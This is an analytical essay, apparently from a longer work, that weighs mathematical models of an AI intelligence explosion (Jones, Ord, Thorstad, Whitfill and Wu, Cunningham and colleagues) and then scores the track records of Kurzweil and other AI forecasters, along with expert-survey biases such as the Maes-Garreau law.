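dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, this reduces to the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty slows it. For example, if λ is 0.75, growth is explosive when β is 0.5 (r = 1.25) but not when β is 1 (r = 0.75).

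Economists often express the same condition using the ratio λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Growth is explosive when this ratio is above 1, because doubling the AI workforce then more than doubles efficiency, which more than doubles the workforce again. Some authors use the letter r for this ratio, so figures from different papers are not always comparable, although both versions have a threshold of 1.

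Good claimed that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that could design better machines, but Jones's model shows that it might not. The model also answers the common criticism of Good that diminishing returns rule out an explosion. It assumes diminishing returns, and an explosion can still occur.

In this model, the amount of artificial labour explodes, which Ord distinguishes from an explosion of intelligence. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains in efficiency, which get more research out of each unit of computing power, from gains in capability, which shrink the share of research tasks that only humans can do. Its model leaves a full account of computing power to later work.

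### Ord on infinity and the length of a round

When modellers use a power of A, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, shows that this comes from the form of the equation they happened to choose. Suppose instead that

dA/dt = A log A

A would grow at the rate dA/dt = A ln A if it were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they learned a little from one another. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, A reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and about 3 × 10^16 after four. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, but A is finite at every date. This is a double exponential, the same kind of curve that Kurzweil drew for computing. Ord found that Kurzweil had defended this equation in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist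 Hans Moravec, arguing that a finite world could hardly produce infinite knowledge.

Ord tests for a singularity by adding up the time each small gain in A takes as A grows without limit. If the total is finite, A reaches infinity at a definite date. The total is infinite when the growth rate is A log A, but finite when the rate is A raised to any power above 1, even 1.001. On its own, this leaves only a narrow range of growth rates that are faster than exponential but don't produce a singularity. Ord says he would have treated it as a footnote if he had not found a second, more important reason for doubt.

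Differential equations describe continuous change, but AI developers work in rounds. They build a system, use it in research, and build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Suppose the first round takes 6 months, the next 3, the next 1.5, and so on. Infinitely many rounds then fit into the first year, and capability would become infinite at the end of it even if each round added only a fixed amount. If every round takes 6 months instead, only a finite number fit before any later date, so capability stays finite even if every round squares it. Starting at 2, it would reach 65,536 after two years and about 2 × 10^19 after three.

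The rounds also have to shrink quickly enough. If round n takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the lengths approach zero and more than 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years, but the total time still grows without limit, so there is no singularity. Ord proves that a singularity occurs in this kind of model exactly when the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to more than any finite amount, so bigger gains can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly.

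Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI system can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but those gains probably run out fast if nothing else in the system changes. He therefore expects capability to grow exponentially at first, at the pace of human research, and then faster than exponentially while AI shortens each generation. Once generations are as short as they can get, he expects growth to become exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally to flatten out below some ceiling.

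That ceiling could be far below the limits of physics. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world. Progress could also stop at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, or the available training data. Ord allows that it could stall even earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started the process.

Whether growth appears to become infinite can also depend on the choice of measure. Ord gives the example of a machine whose average time between mistakes rises to infinity on a certain date. The same machine's percentage of correct answers reaches 100 on that date, which is neither paradoxical nor a sign of unlimited intelligence. Time horizons, which measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, have a similar weakness. An AI system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still learn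 slowly or lack originality.

Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can count for or against an explosion but can't settle the matter, because whether a curve has a singularity depends on its whole course. If capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, many readers of the economic models would take the curve for a hyperbola. But if the monthly rate kept climbing by 10 points, capability would multiply about 310 times in the first year and still never become infinite. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

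As Ord himself says, none of this means that self-improving AI would be slow or safe. If AI merely sped up research tenfold, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. His result counts heavily against a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but only slightly against Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge's horizon might be reached at any pace of progress too fast for people to follow.

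### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes how fast it would grow from there. He argues against the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which he considers so implausible at the outset that only very strong evidence could make it credible. Many defenders of the claim assume hyperbolic growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a well-known 1960 model of world population, in which hyperbolic growth led to an infinite number of people by 2026.

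Thorstad's main argument is that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies kept adding money and people. He argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't remove it.

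But the semiconductor figures support the other side's case more than Thorstad's. To sustain Moore's law, the industry increased its research effort about eighteenfold in 43 years, doubling it roughly every ten years, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the technology, a ratio far above the threshold of 1. If chip research needed only labour, and faster chips supplied it, Jones's model would produce an explosion. Rising difficulty would have stopped a fixed number of researchers, but an AI workforce would grow as chips improved.

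Research also needs inputs other than labour, and Thorstad argues that these can become bottlenecks. If AI speeds up nine tenths of a process without limit and the remaining tenth stays as slow as before, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Chip production depends on mines, factories and power supplies, and Thorstad doubts that engineers could make all of them thousands of times more efficient at once. The argument is strong against growth through many orders of magnitude but weaker against a sharp acceleration, because the process could still run ten times faster, which is the case that worried Ord.

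Thorstad also argues that large increases in computing power have produced only modest gains in performance. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, researchers found that performance improved linearly while computing power grew exponentially. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

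Ord's discussion of measurement answers part of this objection. Chess players use the Elo rating, which is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is more correct than the other. But this reply doesn't cover weather or oil, and advocates still have to answer Thorstad's question of why a large number on some scale of intelligence should bring great powers.

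Bostrom gave a more detailed case for rapid growth. In his model, the rate at which AI improves is the design effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. He argued that recalcitrance could stay low. For example, engineers might simplify the first working emulation of a human brain to make it run faster. Thorstad accepts that they would make such early gains, but sees no reason to think the gains would continue long enough to produce a superintelligence. That objection seems sound, and it applies to most arguments that start from one promising improvement.

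### Whether scarce computing power blocks the loop

The derivation of r held computing power constant and assumed that more artificial researchers could still make progress. But AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which require computing power. An explosion in software alone remains possible if labour can replace experiments, with cleverer researchers choosing fewer and better ones. If every idea needs a large experiment, however, extra researchers will have to wait for computing power to test theirs.

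*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, economists at MIT and Yale, makes this precise using the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labour can stand in for computing power, and the condition for an explosion is the familiar one, λ greater than β. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort, however much labour is added. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as technology advances, and in that case human researchers could have set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu think that fairly implausible.

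Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of four AI developers, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. If companies respond by using a lot more computing power per researcher, the two are probably easy to substitute. Measuring raw computing power gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1. But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the leading models of its day, and those grew so fast that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Counting large experiments instead gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

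So the same 27 yearly observations support opposite answers, depending on what researchers need from their chips. The evidence is too weak to favour either side, partly because Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each company devoted to research. They assumed that it was always a third of what the company used for training. If the true share changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

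Even if σ is below 1, the limit might be a long way off. In one version of the model, with σ at 0.5 and computing power weighted at one tenth, unlimited labour raises research effort tenfold before the supply of chips limits it. With a weight of one half, research effort only doubles. A critic therefore has to show both that a bottleneck exists and how soon it would take effect.

Modellers also reply that computing power need not stay constant. In a 2026 paper, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek added economic feedback, in which more capable AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for more chips and data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that growth in this larger model can accelerate even when software improvements alone would die out, if the combined feedback loops are strong enough.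 They expect the economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop, because someone has to earn the money and build the factories. They also note that the size of the economy might limit investment.

Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI-testing organisation METR, and his co-authors describe other ways the loop could weaken. Suppose that building a model involves two processes of equal cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the cost of that process to zero, total efficiency only doubles, so progress speeds up briefly and then stalls. Algorithmic improvements may also help mainly in very large training runs, in which case better methods would bring little progress until someone had enough chips for such runs. And AI could become excellent at tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of AI research, without becoming much more useful in the rest of the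 economy.

### Estimating the return to research

In Jones's model, when growth is steady, the ratio λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency to have tripled each year, meaning that developers needed a third as much computing power each year to reach the same performance. They take research effort, which combines staff and computing power, to have tripled each year too, so the ratio is 1, exactly on the threshold.

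That result is less informative than it looks, because published estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. The table uses estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues and assumes that research effort triples each year. The last column gives r if researchers also never duplicate work (λ = 1). A smaller λ would bring each value of r closer to 1.

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Growth per year | Ratio λ/β | r if λ = 1 |
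|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Initial training, figure used in the calculation | 3 times | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| All stages, a 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The estimates range from a loop that fades quickly to one that explodes. Earlier work was also inconclusive. According to Whitfill and Wu, a 2024 survey of methods by Ege Erdil and colleagues found it possible that returns to research are high enough for an explosion, but the evidence was imperfect and varied by field. The estimates also describe a period when people did nearly all the work, and returns may change once machines do it.

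To model the present, when AI assists researchers but hasn't replaced them, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the return to research by two other quantities. The first is how much capability rises with efficiency, which they estimate at 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests. The second is how much more research gets done when AI gains one point on that index. Acceleration sustains itself only if the product of all three exceeds 1, which requires a one-point gain to raise research effort by about 15 percent. They estimate the actual increase per point at around 9 percent since early 2025, based on a survey of Anthropic's engineers that probably overstates the benefit. They conclude that AI has not reached self-sustaining acceleration but may be getting closer.

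The conclusion depends on the return to research being 1. If it were 2.1, as the highest estimate in the table implies, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the 9 percent figure would already exceed it. The assumed return could equally be too high. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to it is lower than these calculations assume, and the threshold is higher.

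## How past predictions have scored

Mathematical models can't settle the dispute, so both sides also argue from the advocates' record of predictions. If Kurzweil's method has worked for decades, his dates for human-level AI and the singularity deserve some trust even from people who doubt his curves. Kurzweil puts his accuracy at 86 percent, but others who have checked his predictions report figures from 7 percent to about half. The gap comes partly from disagreement about the facts, but more from disagreement about which sentences to count as predictions and what would make them true.

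### One chapter, several marks

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published around the start of 1999, describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Early in 2010 he told the blogger Michael Anissimov that he had made 108 predictions for 2009. He called 89 of them entirely correct, 13 essentially correct, 3 partly correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 wrong, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). By October he had divided the same material into 147 predictions. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) marks 115 of these entirely correct, 12 essentially correct (a year or two late), 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Counting those 12 as correct gives him 127 out of 147, or 86 percent.

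Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the chapter on 2009 and drew ten at random. He judged five more or less true and four more or less false, and couldn't classify the last. If 86 percent of the paragraphs were true by his standard, a random draw of nine would contain five or fewer true ones only about 3 percent of the time. So the difference probably comes from Armstrong marking more strictly than Kurzweil, rather than from an unlucky draw.

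Armstrong then broke the chapter into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each one on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine volunteers judged 42 percent of the statements true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A separate group, recruited through a website for volunteers, judged 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false.

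Armstrong listed 105 statements from the 2019 predictions, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgments of them. He asked the volunteers to judge the statements against the world of 2019, because the pandemic had changed so much by the time they were marking. They rated about 12 percent of the statements true, 12 percent weakly true, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false, and couldn't decide on about 10 percent.

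The software engineer Dan Luu gave Kurzweil's predictions the lowest score, 7 percent. He started with an article by Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. Diamandis had repeated the 86 percent figure and cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu found an archived copy of the list from when the article came out and scored the predictions on it.

| Scorer | Statements | Judges | Right | Wrong |
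|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | Kurzweil | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong, first group | 172 for 2009 | 9 volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| Armstrong, second group | 172 for 2009 | Other volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong, later study | 105 for 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | Luu | 7% | Not given |

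"Right" includes predictions that Kurzweil rated "essentially correct" and those that the volunteers rated "weakly true". "Wrong" in his early 2010 count includes the two predictions he thought were ten years off.

These percentages don't measure the same thing. Armstrong's later list contains predictions for twenty years ahead instead of ten, and Wikipedia's editors chose what to include themselves. Even for 2009, the scorers divided the same chapter into 63, 108, 147 or 172 pieces, which affects the result. Suppose a sentence contains four independent claims, each with an 80 percent chance of coming true. Scoring the claims separately would give the forecaster 80 percent on average, while requiring the whole sentence to be true would give about 41 percent.

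Splitting a prediction into parts can also give credit for a failed forecast. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list treated these as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half credit even though nobody had built the intelligent roads.

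The scorers also don't adjust for difficulty. The prediction for 2019 that the volunteers rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The runner-up, a more impressive prediction, was that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption but privacy would remain a political problem because databases recorded almost everything they did. Both count equally in the percentage. It is hard to call even 42 percent good or bad without knowing how other informed people would have done in 1999. Armstrong thought 42 percent was respectable for ten-year forecasts, and he credited Kurzweil with writing down and dating his predictions, which most forecasters don't do.

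All the judges knew whose predictions they were marking, and Kurzweil had an obvious interest in the result. A better study would hide the author's name and reverse each statement for half the judges, so that some marked "translating telephones are commonly used" and the others "translating telephones are not commonly used". If most judges in both groups answered "true", the wording would be too vague to score.

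### The computer that disappeared

Kurzweil has made one prediction several times, and it shows how much a prediction's score depends on how it is marked. At the TED conference in 2005 he said, "By 2010 computers will disappear," meaning that they would be so small that people would embed them in clothing and in their surroundings. Marcott, in *Prediction*, a post for MIT's alumni association, describes the forecast as an extrapolation from Kurzweil's theory that technological evolution accelerates, so it is a fair test of his method. Kurzweil's 2005 book similarly predicted that computers arriving around 2010 would be "essentially invisible". His 1999 book made a stronger prediction for 2019, that there would be computers in walls, tables, chairs, desks, clothing, jewelry and bodies.

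Kurzweil marked the version in his 2005 book correct, pointing out that people wore iPods on their sleeves and that hearing aids contained computers. He also cited a market research firm's estimate that about 500 million processors went into wearable products in 2009, including some 25 million in clothing. By that standard, a computer counts as invisible if it is small or sits inside something else. Someone who required most people to stop noticing their computers would have marked the prediction wrong, since laptops and phones were in plain view.

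The version for 2019 could count as one claim or as eight, one for invisibility and one for each of the seven places. A marker who split it would probably pass the claim about jewelry, because of smartwatches, and fail the one about chairs. Armstrong kept it whole. His volunteers disagreed somewhat, and their marks had a standard deviation of 0.84 on a scale where an even split between "true" and "false" would have given 2. Luu quotes another version, in which computers vanish as distinct objects by 2010 and people visit websites in virtual reality. He reads it so literally that he barely discusses whether it came true.

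John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, asked in *IEEE Spectrum* whether Kurzweil's prediction that computers would disappear was, read loosely, already true when he made it. Handspring's Treo and the BlackBerry smartphone both came out in 2002, so many people in the TED audience may have had a "disappeared" computer in their pockets. The prediction failed if read literally, and the loose reading amounts to little more than a claim that phones and other small devices would get better and more popular. Rennie makes a similar point about Kurzweil's 1990 forecast of a society that used computer networks every day, since by 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

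Rennie argues that Kurzweil's predictions "come with so many loopholes that they border on the unfalsifiable", and Kurzweil's own review supports this in places. He had predicted that databases would hold patients' lifetime records. Only 38 percent of American doctors surveyed in 2008 used even partly electronic records, but he marked the prediction correct because he hadn't said the practice would be common. He had also predicted that translating telephones would be "commonly used". By his own account, nobody sold one until June 2009, but he defended the prediction by citing the popularity of new phone apps later that year and arguing that "commonly used" doesn't mean ubiquitous. He was stricter elsewhere, giving himself only partial credit for predicting that doctors would routinely consult expert systems by voice.

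A passage on cancer in the 1999 book shows another way to avoid being proved wrong. In the main text, Kurzweil predicts only that a new class of drugs will help reduce the disease. In an imagined conversation, a woman from the future tells him he was too cautious, because the drugs have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. He replies that he wasn't willing to predict that. Rennie calls this having it both ways, which seems fair, because readers come away with the bold forecast even though Kurzweil takes responsibility only for the modest one.

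Calling the predictions as a whole "unfalsifiable" is too strong. Armstrong's volunteers readily rejected many of them and couldn't decide on only about a tenth. Everyone who marked the prediction that phone calls in 2019 would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays at the eye called it false. Those who marked four other predictions for that year, all about virtual reality or convincing remote presence, also rejected them unanimously. Most of the predictions were fairly clear to people reading them fresh, and the trouble comes mainly from the meanings Kurzweil gives them afterwards.

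### The exchange with Knapp

In March 2012 Alex Knapp of *Forbes* reviewed twelve of the predictions for 2009 and found most of them wrong. The magazine *The New Atlantis* chose as its favourite the forecast that advances in computing would bring continued economic expansion, but in 2009 the United States was in its worst recession since the 1930s.

*Forbes* published Kurzweil's reply, much of which appears in 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012). He objected that Knapp had checked twelve of 147 predictions and had misjudged several of those. Knapp had called the forecast about speech recognition "not even close". Kurzweil answered that people were dictating text messages on their phones and speaking to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and that "text is text". He cited the video game *Guitar Hero* as an example of people making music with computers. Knapp had equated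 bioengineered medicine with gene therapy, and Kurzweil replied by citing a stem cell treatment for damaged hearts.

Kurzweil was right that twelve chosen predictions can't establish an overall score, since whoever chooses them can favor failures or successes. Armstrong's random sample avoids that problem, and its score was still far below 86 percent. Kurzweil was also right that "bioengineering" covers more than gene therapy. His answer on speech is weaker. He had forecast that most text would come from dictation, and the fact that many people dictate messages doesn't show that. His own review had given that forecast only partial credit.

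Kurzweil marked his prediction about driverless cars wrong because the technology was still experimental, even though Google's cars had driven more than 200,000 miles. The cars' existence might have been enough to count it as correct under the rule he used for patient records. It's difficult to find a consistent standard behind the 86 percent accuracy he claimed, but he didn't resolve every doubt in his own favour.

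### Right, but late

Kurzweil's admirers often say that he gets the facts right and the dates wrong. He makes a similar defense, arguing that even if a technology arrives three years late, his picture of the future was much better than his critics', because they said his predictions would take decades or centuries to come true, or never would.

One of his forecasts about hardware fits this well. He had expected a top supercomputer in 2009 to perform 20 quadrillion operations per second. The fastest machine in 2010 reached about an eighth of that, and IBM planned to have a machine running at the full speed in 2012. Three years is a small error in a forecast made more than ten years ahead. But his allowance for lateness varies. In his reply to Knapp, he counted predictions for 2009 as "essentially correct" if they came true in 2010 or 2011, which would exclude IBM's machine. In his 2010 review,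 he gave predictions for 2010 until as late as 2013 to come true.

Armstrong proposed marking the 2019 list again in 2029, in case Kurzweil is ten years too early, and in 2039, in case everything takes twice as long as he expects. A ten-year delay would move Kurzweil's date for human-level AI from 2029 to 2039 and his date for the singularity from 2045 to 2055. If everything takes twice as long, counting from his 2005 book, those dates become 2053 and 2085.

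A constant ten-year delay can't be right for the whole record. The 2009 list looked only about ten years ahead, so with that delay none of its changes should have begun by 2009, yet laptops had overtaken desktop computers and wireless networks had spread. Progress at half the predicted speed fits the scores better. Kurzweil's predictions would then be five years late in 2009 and ten years late in 2019, and the share of statements that volunteers accepted fell from 42 percent for 2009 to 24 percent for 2019. This is only a hint, because the two groups of volunteers marked different lists.

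Armstrong noticed a weakness in marking the list again. Most of the statements describe technologies that stay common once they become common, so the score will tend to rise with time even if Kurzweil's theory is wrong. Some predictions will also come true by accident. For example, Kurzweil expected most teaching and meetings to be remote by 2019, and both predictions seemed to come true in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

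The defence is less useful because the delays are irregular, so people cannot reliably correct Kurzweil's new dates. The supercomputer was about three years late, and the virtual reality in his 2019 forecasts is still far from everyday life. Waymo, Google's sister company, now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, but they use ordinary roads, not the intelligent highways he described. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016, as Luu points out, he had postponed the date by eighteen years, to 2029, so the event was further away than it had been in 2001.

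### Other forecasters, by the same standard

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might automate its own research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had been one of Armstrong's 34 volunteers. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it concluded that AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later revised this to "more like 75%". An event that the scenario places two years ahead would take just over three years at 65 percent of the predicted pace, or two years and eight months at 75 percent.

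Like Kurzweil, the group graded its own forecasts. But it measured how far events lagged behind them, which lets readers adjust the remaining dates. Its 65 percent can't be compared with Kurzweil's 86 percent. A grader who marked each of the group's forecasts true or false on its due date could fail nearly all the numerical ones, even if each was only a few months late.

In April 2024, Elon Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the following year, or within two years. No system clearly met that description in 2025 or by the spring of 2026. Musk has since claimed that the singularity has arrived, but that doesn't make his earlier forecast correct.

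Skeptics have made bad forecasts too. Luu recalls that Steve Ballmer, then the head of Microsoft, gave the iPhone "no chance" of winning a significant share of the market. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. After an informal look, Luu thinks well-known pessimists have done no better than optimists. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported that experts had expected AI systems to score 14 percent on a hard coding test, but the systems reached 33 percent. This is only one test, but it is evidence against assuming that cautious forecasts are safer.

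The roboticist Rodney Brooks, one of the best-known critics of AI hype, has tracked his predictions more carefully than most. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and he has reviewed them every New Year since. Many say that something will happen no earlier than a given year. Such a prediction fails only if the technology arrives early, whereas one of Kurzweil's usually fails only if it arrives late. Since most much-discussed inventions take longer than their promoters expect, Brooks can often be right by predicting delay. He may still deserve credit, because many investors expected the opposite, but his hit rate and Kurzweil's aren't comparable.

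Dividing hits by attempts rewards people for predicting that little will change. Luu also gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, mostly for taking the conservative side of other people's rash bets. The programmer Steve Yegge got 50 percent for much more ambitious forecasts about the software industry, and thought readers had been too generous to him. It would be fairer to ask each forecaster for probabilities on the same set of questions, then check whether the things they called 80 percent likely happened about 80 percent of the time. Kurzweil rarely gives probabilities, so nobody can score him this way.

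### What the record says about new predictions

A track record is most informative when the new prediction resembles the old ones. Kurzweil's predictions have been most accurate on the cost and speed of computing, though even there progress has fallen behind his published curve. They have been least accurate on how soon people would adopt a technology and on anything that depends on biology or virtual reality. His 2029 date for human-level AI falls partly within his stronger subjects, because it depends on software and cheap computing. His account of people merging with machines depends on medicine and on surgeons' access to the brain, so his record gives less reason to trust it.

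There is also less evidence than the number of predictions suggests. Dozens of the 147 depend on chips becoming smaller and cheaper. If chips had stopped improving in 1999, those predictions would have failed together, so their success is closer to one confirmed forecast than to dozens. None of the predictions tests what would happen after machines surpassed people, because that hasn't happened yet, so even a perfect score on laptops would be very little evidence about Good's intelligence explosion.

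Luu thinks a forecaster's method matters more than the raw score. The accurate forecasters he found knew their subjects in detail and studied their own mistakes, while the inaccurate ones applied one or two big ideas to everything and remembered their successes. He puts Kurzweil in the second group because Kurzweil kept extending the same curves after many of the resulting predictions had failed. Luu admits that he chose his good examples from memory, so his comparison is suggestive at best. Ballmer is also a difficult case for his argument, since few people had better information about the industry. The criticism of Kurzweil still seems right, because Kurzweil's October 2010 review accepts only three outright errors, which leaves him little to learn from.

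### The bet with Kapor

One of Kurzweil's predictions is the subject of a bet, so he can't reinterpret it by himself. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet him that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The stake is $20,000, which goes with any interest to a charity that the winner names. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

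*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) set out the rules and left the detailed procedures to a committee. Three judges each interview four candidates, one machine and three people, for two hours apiece. The machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. This test is much harder than the public contests that have produced most claims that a machine passed the Turing test.

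Kurzweil has taken the difficulty seriously. In 2014 the organisers of an event in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil responded by posting a transcript to show how poor the program was, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported stronger results in 2025. In five-minute conversations, people picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it had been told to adopt a persona. A two-hour conversation with a determined judge would give a machine many more chances to make a mistake.

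The bet still appears to be open. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, and in October 2025 their combined forecast gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning. That is high for a prediction that many AI researchers and neuroscientists once called unrealistic, and it doesn't fit the idea that everything takes twice as long as he expects. But winning would support his date more than his reasoning, because he expected machines to pass by using a reverse-engineered model of the human brain, whereas GPT-4.5 learned from enormous quantities of text.

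In a film Kurzweil made about the singularity, a machine called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil argues that his vision would still have been "essentially correct" if that happened, but he accepts that he would lose his bet with Kapor and the money would go to Kapor's charity.

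## Expert surveys and the dates forecasters give

Kurzweil predicts that in 2029, the year he turns 81, AI will reach human level and medicine will begin to lengthen life as fast as people age. Some critics suspect that advocates place the singularity just inside their own lifetimes because they hope it will save them from death.

### Maes's plot and Kelly's law

The suspicion that forecasters choose dates within their own lifetimes goes back to a 1993 talk, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", by Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Several of her colleagues expected to live on by copying their minds into computers. For everyone she could find who had publicly predicted this, Maes plotted the predicted date beside the year the forecaster would turn seventy. According to Rodney Brooks, whose account of the talk Kelly quotes in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, the years matched in every case.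 Maes never wrote up the talk or kept the data.

In a 2007 essay, Kevin Kelly collected all the predictions of the singularity he could find. Half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming that everyone lives to 100. The computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau had noticed similar hopefulness about other technologies, so Kelly named a law after them. It holds that most of the favourable predictions people make about future technology fall within their own lifetimes.

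Kelly's numbers hardly support his law, because half isn't most and 100 is a generous lifespan. A forty-year-old who expects to live to 100 can predict any date up to sixty years ahead and still fit the law. Maes's version is more precise, but nobody can check it without her data.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Kaj Sotala tested the precise version of the claim, that forecasters predict human-level AI will arrive at the end of their own lives. They used a database of 95 dated predictions and could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of them. If the claim were true, most of those 55 dates would fall close to the forecasters' expected deaths. Only 12, or 22 percent, came within five years on either side.

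AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes another test on a version of the same data. If the law held, older people should predict much shorter waits for AI. For example, a thirty-year-old might predict fifty years and a seventy-year-old ten. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

Both tests used predictions of human-level AI, which wouldn't by itself save anyone from death. AI Impacts suggests that wishful thinking might more strongly affect predictions of uploading, the kind Maes had plotted. The tests are strong evidence against the law as a general claim about AI forecasts, but it might still hold for people who look forward to merging with machines.

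Kurzweil is one of those people, and he doesn't fit Maes's pattern. He was born in 1948 and turned 70 in 2018, eleven years before 2029, his date for human-level AI. He would be 97 in 2045. Both dates fit Kelly's assumption that everyone lives to 100, though 2045 barely does. Elsewhere in the essay, Kelly gives the baby boomers about 80 years, which fits 2029 almost perfectly but clearly doesn't fit 2045. With three lifespans and two dates to choose from, a critic can usually find a match.

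### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Of 62 expert predictions, 34 percent put AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39 percent of 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that there was no sign that expertise improved the predicted dates.

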